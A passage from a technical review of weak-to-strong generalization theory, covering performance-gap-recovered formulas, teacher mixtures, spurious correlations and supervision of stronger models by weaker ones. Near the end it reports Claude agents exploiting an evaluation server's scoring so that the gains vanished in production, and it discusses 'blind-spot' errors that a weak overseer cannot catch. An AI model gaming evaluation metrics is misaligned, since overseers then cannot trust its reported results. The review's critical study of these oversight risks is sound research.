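In general, a developer can estimate the missing term ⟨f, g − s⟩ by averaging the true label times g − s over a small labelled sample. This is the usual comparison of teacher and student on held-out data, except that the terms that don't involve true labels are estimated from the much larger unlabelled sample. The number of labels needed to establish the sign of a gain grows with the variance of the noise and with the inverse square of the gain's absolute size.

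Testing many teachers at once requires more true labels only if the teachers involve different questions. One of Li and Cai's simulations measured how many labels were needed to get the sign of every teacher's gain right in at least 90% of trials. When all the teachers involved the same question, 100 to 110 labels were enough for any number of teachers from 2 to 256. When the questions were unrelated, the number needed rose from 175 for 2 teachers to 749 for 256.

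The chosen mixture's expected excess loss over the best mixture is at most of order d/n, where n is now the number of true labels set aside for choosing it and d is the effective number of unresolved comparisons. With five teachers and no other knowledge, d is at most 4, so 400 labels with a residual variance of 1 reduce the expected excess loss to about 0.01. Knowing the teachers' training rules can reduce d.

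With enough true labels, a developer should train the strong model on them directly. Li and Cai estimate how many are enough for Gaussian data. If the noise variance is 1, the target has an effective dimension of 100 in the student's representation, d is 4, and the best mixture leaves an excess error of 0.1, the advantage of choosing among weak teachers ends at about (100 − 4)/0.1 = 960 true labels.

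### How both results can be right

Teacher A from the first example shows how the score and the impossibility result fit together. When the target is c, it predicts 0.6c + 0.49a, and its student, trained without a penalty, predicts 0.6c. Both predictions would be exactly the same if the target were 0.2c + 0.98a, provided the teacher had the same feature and was ideally trained.

| | Target c | Target 0.2c + 0.98a |
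|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| PredGap | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Ceiling's error | 0 | 0.96 |
| Student's error | 0.16 | 1.12 |
| Gain | 0.24 | −0.72 |

The score is the same for both targets because it depends only on the representations. It also bounds PredGap correctly for both, since the bound holds for every possible set of labels. But it leaves out the ceiling's error, which turns a gain of 0.24 into a loss of 0.72. Xue and colleagues argue that a nearly perfect ceiling is plausible for a future superhuman model. Under that assumption, the second target is impossible and PredGap nearly equals the student's error, but checking the assumption requires true labels.

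Xue and colleagues say on the ICML website that their quantity can be used to estimate weak-to-strong performance without labelled data. Their experiments support the narrower claim that it can rank teachers for a given student on a given task. A rank correlation doesn't provide an estimate of any student's error or a threshold for the quantity below which the student can be expected to beat its teacher.

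The two approaches share some mathematics. If neither model has a penalty, a teacher's leakage is at most the score times the size of the weak labels. A low score therefore limits how much the hidden part of the target can change the gain. This makes the gain more predictable, but not necessarily positive. An unpenalised score of 0 means that the teacher's features can express everything the student's features can. A student of an ideally trained teacher then matches its own ceiling exactly, so more accurate labels from another teacher could not improve it. It still cannot beat its teacher, which is already the best fit on a set of features that includes the student's own.

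## Which observed trends do the theories reproduce?

The theories prove that a student can beat its teacher and that training for too long can destroy this advantage. They reproduce the other observations of Burns and colleagues less well. Some of these have been derived only in toy cases or under untested assumptions about large models, and no theorem covers the confidence loss.

| Observation | Closest theoretical account | Status |
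|---|---|---|
| Students beat their teachers | Projection identity, misfit theorem, random feature networks, expansion bounds | Theorems, each with a condition on the teacher's errors |
| PGR depends on teacher size | Quadratic limit | Theorem for some random feature networks, with the right direction |
| PGR depends on student size | Projection identity | Toy cases, which allow either a rise or a fall |
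| Larger students copy fewer errors | Dong and colleagues' variance formula | Follows if larger models need fewer directions for the task |
| Training too long hurts | Random feature networks | Theorem |
| The confidence loss helps on language tasks | Early stopping | Analogy |
| Full fine-tuning and linear probing differ | Awano and Suzuki's trained features | Analogy |

### How PGR behaves inside the theories

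PGR is easy to calculate in a simplified version of an example that Xue and colleagues use. The teacher has a single feature that mixes the target with irrelevant noise. The target's share of the feature's squared size is η, the signal strength. If the target has size 1, an ideally trained teacher predicts η times the target plus some noise, and its error is 1 − η. The student can express the target but not the noise, so it predicts η times the target and has an error of (1 − η)². The ceiling is perfect, so

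PGR = [(1 − η) − (1 − η)²] / (1 − η) = η.

The quadratic limit leads to the same result. If the teacher's error is L and the student's is L², the PGR with a perfect ceiling is 1 − L. For poor teachers, the exact limit allows a student error somewhat below L².

| Teacher's error | Student's error at L² | PGR at L² | Highest PGR under the exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
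| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

With a weaker teacher, the gap to the ceiling is therefore wider and the student recovers a smaller share of it. This agrees with the findings that PGR rises with teacher size on both language tasks and chess, and that it is near zero for the smallest chess teachers.

Suppose a teacher answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability a. Scaling its answers to minimise squared error gives L = 1 − (2a − 1)², so the PGR at L² is (2a − 1)². This is 0.04 for a teacher with 60% accuracy, 0.25 for 75% and 0.64 for 90%. Teachers that often misjudge which reply people prefer would then produce low PGRs, as they did in reward modelling. The comparison is loose, since the experiments calculated PGR from accuracy and their ceilings were imperfect. The teacher's weakness also can't be the whole explanation, because first training the student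 on the dialogues raised PGR in reward modelling with the same weak labels. The formula 1 − L can't account for this increase, since it does not depend on the student.

### Why student size is harder to explain

The projection identity gives a version of PGR that does depend on the student. Let A be the ceiling's error and I the part of the teacher's error that the student copies. The student's error is then A + I, and

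PGR = 1 − I / (L − A).

Suppose L is 10, A is 2 and I is 4, so the gain is 4 and the PGR is 0.5. A larger student can express the rest of the target, which lowers A to 0. If the teacher has learned nothing about this part of the target, the student cannot learn it from the weak labels, so I rises to 6, the student's error stays at 6, and the PGR falls to 0.4. The PGR on chess also fell as the student grew.

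PGR rose on the language tasks, which is also consistent with the identity. If the larger student's features also match the teacher's errors less closely, so that I falls to 2, the gain is 8 and the PGR is 0.8. The identity doesn't predict which case will occur on a given task.

The example where PGR falls reproduces the observed trend in PGR but not the trend in agreement between student and teacher. In the example, the larger student reproduces exactly the same weak labels as the smaller one, so misfit, and therefore agreement, does not change. But Burns and colleagues found that agreement fell with student size on chess too.

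Under Dong and colleagues' formula, larger students can agree less with their teacher if they need fewer directions for a task and share fewer of them with the teacher. Better pretrained language models tend to need fewer directions. But nobody has measured the overlap in the experiments where larger students copied fewer errors, so this explanation is still untested.

Model size may not be the right variable. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, Pythia students improved with further pretraining at a fixed size, and the accuracy of a linear probe predicted their performance better than pretraining loss did. Large and small pretrained models differ in both size and the quality of their representations, and most of the theories deal more with the representation.

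### What the confidence loss might be doing

The confidence loss replaces the weak label g with (1 − α)g plus α times the student's own rounded prediction. A short calculation shows why the rounding matters. Without it, the difference between the target and the student's prediction s would be

(1 − α)g + αs − s = (1 − α)(g − s).

The student would still move towards the weak label, but more slowly. With α at 0.75, it would train at a quarter of the normal speed, which is equivalent to stopping early.

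With rounding, the student's final answer depends on which way it already leans. Suppose the weak label is 0.3, α is 0.75 and the rounding threshold is 0.5. The target is then 0.075 if the student leans towards "no" and 0.825 if it leans towards "yes". Both are stable, because each agrees with the student's existing answer. Even a weak label of 1 cannot overturn a "no", since the target is then only 0.25. Once α rises above one half, the loss therefore preserves the answers the student reached early in training, whether or not they are correct.

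This suggests a connection with theories of early stopping. If the student learns the correct pattern before it learns the teacher's mistakes, its early answers are better than the weak labels and worth preserving. The slightly negative effect on small students would also make sense, because their early answers are presumably worse. But no theorem yet shows when the loss helps, and the calculation assumes that each prediction can change independently, although a network's predictions all depend on the same weights.

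Awano and Suzuki also favour stopping early because the student keeps the features it needs for other tasks. This would not explain the reward-modelling result of Burns and colleagues, where overtraining reduced accuracy on the teacher's own task.

### Accuracy, squared error and trained features

Most of the theorems concern squared error, while most of the experiments report accuracy, and the two measures can give quite different PGRs. In the film-review example, the ridge student classifies all four kinds of review correctly, so its PGR is 1 when measured by accuracy. Its PGR is only 0.58 when measured by squared error, because its predictions have the right signs but are too small in magnitude.

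In Moniri and Hassani's first mechanism, the student gains only by shrinking all the weights by a common factor, which doesn't change the sign of the output. If that sign were the answer to a yes-or-no question, the student would give the same answers as its teacher, so this mechanism alone would produce no gain in Burns and colleagues' accuracy experiments. Theories in which the student removes specific patterns from the weak labels don't have this problem, since removing a pattern can change signs. The expansion bounds and Wu and Sahai's theorem avoid it because they deal with classification directly.

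The difference between full fine-tuning and linear probing remains largely unexplained. Kernel theories allow for a difference but do not predict which method should do better. In Awano and Suzuki's theory, a latent feature grows stronger during training, which would be consistent with the higher accuracy of full fine-tuning, but their theorem includes no comparison with a linear probe.

### Do students learn more from teachers with different errors?

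Dong and colleagues' theory predicts larger gains when teacher and student have less in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea on language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and used the confidence loss to train each pair on 15 of the language tasks.

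Before this training, they measured how similar the two models' errors were, beyond what accuracy alone would produce. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and full agreement, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues applied the same principle to the models' probabilities instead of their final answers.

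The correlation between similarity and the student's improvement was −0.85. Controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models shrank it to −0.35, which is still statistically significant. Most of the original correlation therefore probably reflects how good the teacher was compared with the untrained student. The improvement also appears to be measured from the student's own starting accuracy, so it differs from the student's gain over the teacher.

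| Averages over 180 training runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before weak-to-strong training | 75.1% |
| Weak teacher | 79.2% |
| Student after weak-to-strong training | 82.5% |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3% |
| Ceiling combined with the teacher's knowledge | 89.2% |

These averages give a PGR of 3.3/7.1, or 46%. Goel and colleagues argue that the usual ceiling, the accuracy of the strong model trained on true labels, is too low because the teacher also has knowledge that this training does not provide. The student was right on 71.9% of the test inputs that the ceiling model got right and the teacher got wrong. It was also right on 42.2% of those that the teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong, which they attribute to knowledge from the teacher.

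The 42.2% needs a baseline, because a second copy of the ceiling model, trained on true labels with a different random seed, would also get some of the first copy's mistakes right. Only accuracy above the second copy's would be evidence of knowledge from the teacher.

Under these theories, a student can outperform a ceiling model trained on few true labels, as in Dong and colleagues' example, but it cannot outperform the best predictor its features allow.

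Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and measured similarity between models from different developers within each group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, strong models will have less to learn from one another. This finding is less informative about weak-to-strong training, because the study compared models of similar capability rather than small models with large ones.

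### What happens when the data are unbalanced?

A teacher can learn to rely on a feature that merely correlates with the right answer. Photographs usually show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model may use the background to identify the animal. It then does badly on the minority group of animals in unusual surroundings. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) extends Dong and colleagues' theory to this problem.

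Both models in the theory can express the target. Each has core features, which describe the animal, and further features that combine the animal with its background. The student has no more of these combinations than the teacher does. Let m_true be the minority's share of the truly labelled inputs, m_weak its share of the weakly labelled ones and m_test its share of the test inputs. If the models have no background features in common and weak labels are abundant, the errors are proportional to

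teacher: p + M(m_test − m_true)²

student: 1 + M(m_weak − m_true)²

where p is one plus the number of background features the teacher uses, and M measures how far apart the two groups lie in those features. With p = 2, M = 20 and a balanced test set, the results are as follows.

| Minority share, true labels | Minority share, weak labels | Teacher's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
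| 10% | 10% | 5.2 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.2 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 | −0.6 |

In the second row, giving the student balanced data surprisingly makes it worse. A fitted line is most accurate near the average of the inputs used to fit it, and similarly the teacher's errors are smallest, on average, for the mixture of groups it was trained on. A student without the teacher's background features averages the teacher's errors over its own inputs. If its inputs contain a different mixture, the errors are larger and the student fits them using the features of the animal itself.

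The loss in the last row is less certain than the general pattern, because the formulas count only the spread of the background features within each group. If the features form two separate clusters, as the paper's definition suggests, the distance between the clusters adds to the spread and makes the teacher's estimates more reliable. Recalculating the last row with this added spread gives errors of about 2.1 for the teacher and 1.3 for the student, when the student's own background features do not separate the groups. The student still gains, but less than it would with matching shares.

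Liu and colleagues tested the theory on four image datasets with teacher-student pairs drawn from five pretrained vision models, training only a classifier on frozen features. When teachers had learned from the original, unbalanced data, the average gain was positive on all four datasets if the student's data were equally unbalanced, and it fell as the student's data became more balanced. When teachers had learned from balanced data, the gain increased with the minority share in the student's data. The theory concerns squared error, but it predicted these trends in classification accuracy, at least for frozen features.

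They also tried to improve the students when the shares did not match. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they retrained each student on the inputs where it was most confident, using a loss that puts less weight on labels that strongly conflict with the student's predictions. For students with balanced data and biased teachers, this selection tended to remove minority inputs and bring the two shares closer together. The retraining raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. Keeping all the inputs lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points relative to the full method, and using the ordinary loss lowered it by 0.5 to 3.5.

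The modified loss also fits the explanation of overtraining in *From Linear to Nonlinear*. In the earlier example, the 300 wrong labels outweighed the 600 correct ones by 270 to 60. At the strongest setting of the modified loss, every input has weight 0.09, so the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones by 54 to 27.

There is still little theory about other kinds of distribution shift. Liu and colleagues mention one earlier paper, by Jeon and colleagues (2025), that set out to improve weak-to-strong training under such shifts.

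### When the student misreads the task

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as a mixture of hidden concepts, each producing a different kind of answer. In this framework, fine-tuning changes how often the model uses each concept but not what each one produces. The learner has the untuned strong model and labels from a tuned but biased weak model.

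In the regression version of this theory, training on weak labels does not converge to the right answer, even with unlimited data. Label refinement, an alternative method, has a similar problem. In this method, the strong model sees examples of the weak labels in its prompt and then writes new labels itself. Suppose the correct mixture uses concept 1 for 70% of answers and concept 2 for 30%, and the strong model identifies the intended concept 90% of the time. It will use concept 1 for 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%, of its new labels. Collecting more of these labels does not change this figure.

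Someone who knew the 90% figure could calculate the 70% from the 66%. Somerstep and colleagues describe a similar idealised procedure, called deconvolution, which converges to the right answer, but they do not consider it practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

A student may still be much better than its teacher even if its error never disappears. But in their experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak models' answers. Refinement also did worse than training on answers from a capable model. The gains on yes-or-no questions may therefore not carry over to written solutions, where the student can imitate faulty reasoning as well as wrong answers.

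### Confident mistakes where the teacher is unsure

A student's average error may not reveal mistakes that its teacher would be unable to catch. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in Llama models trained on two datasets of human preferences between replies. They compared four ways of combining supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

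Each model's confidence score, from 0 to 1, measures how strongly the model favours the reply that people preferred. The paper counts a student's error as "blind-spot deception" if the student's score is below 0.25 while the teacher's is between 0.25 and 0.75. Despite its name, the measure does not require intent to deceive. The share of such errors ranged from 0.2% to 45.7% across the eight combinations of pipeline and dataset.

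This share rose with the variance of the student's scores (rank correlation 0.93). Its correlation with the covariance between student and teacher was only 0.60. Osooli and colleagues call the evidence exploratory because it comes from eight settings in one model family. The relationship with variance is also partly arithmetical. In the least variable setting, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so the 0.25 cutoff is more than two standard deviations below the midpoint, compared with less than one in the most variable setting.

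The results do not test the misfit theorem. The paper's bound, which holds for any two predictors, is that the student's error is at most (√teacher's error + √misfit)². In the projection example where the teacher's error is 25 and the misfit is 16, the bound is 81, while the student's error is 9. A larger misfit raises this bound, whereas in the misfit theorem it lowers the student's error.

### How much can a better method recover?

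A more recent result suggests that PGR depends heavily on the training method. In the experiments reported in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters taught one with 4 billion on a chat dataset. Two human researchers spent a week improving four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents then worked on the same problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

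If the student's error were close to the square of its teacher's and the ceiling were perfect, a PGR of 0.97 would require a teacher error of only 0.03. The result does not contradict the theory, because the ceiling here was not perfect and the methods may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. But it shows that the same two models can produce very different PGRs, which a formula based only on their representations cannot capture.

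The result may not generalise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that did the work had access to an evaluation server, and that the improvement vanished in production. Repeated scoring on such a server can give a method indirect access to the true labels. In a technical post, Anthropic says that the agents exploited the scoring in ways it had not anticipated, and stresses the need for metrics that agents can improve without overfitting.

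### Shared and systematic mistakes

A teacher and a student can share a mistake because the student readily learns the teacher's wrong pattern, or because both lack the same part of the right answer. PGR falls when the student copies a wrong pattern, but it does not detect what both models lack.

Adding to the target a part with a squared size of 9 that neither model can express raises the errors of the teacher, the student and the ceiling by 9 each. The gain and the PGR stay the same, so the PGR can be high even when all three models miss a large part of the target.

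Using several teachers reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose each of nine teachers has a shared error of 4 and an unrelated error of 9. Averaging their labels reduces the total error from 13 to 5, but the shared error is still 4. Li and Cai show that comparing teachers identifies the differences between their errors but not the error they have in common.

Collecting more labels averages out random errors, but it reinforces errors that depend on something the student can recognise. Theories that assume random errors therefore overestimate how well human supervision works.

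Human mistakes include both kinds. A tired rater sometimes clicks the wrong button, more or less at random. A rater who consistently prefers confident answers, even false ones, makes errors that depend on tone. A strong language model has learned from large amounts of human text, so it probably represents tone very well. It could learn the rater's preference early in training, in which case stopping early would not remove it.
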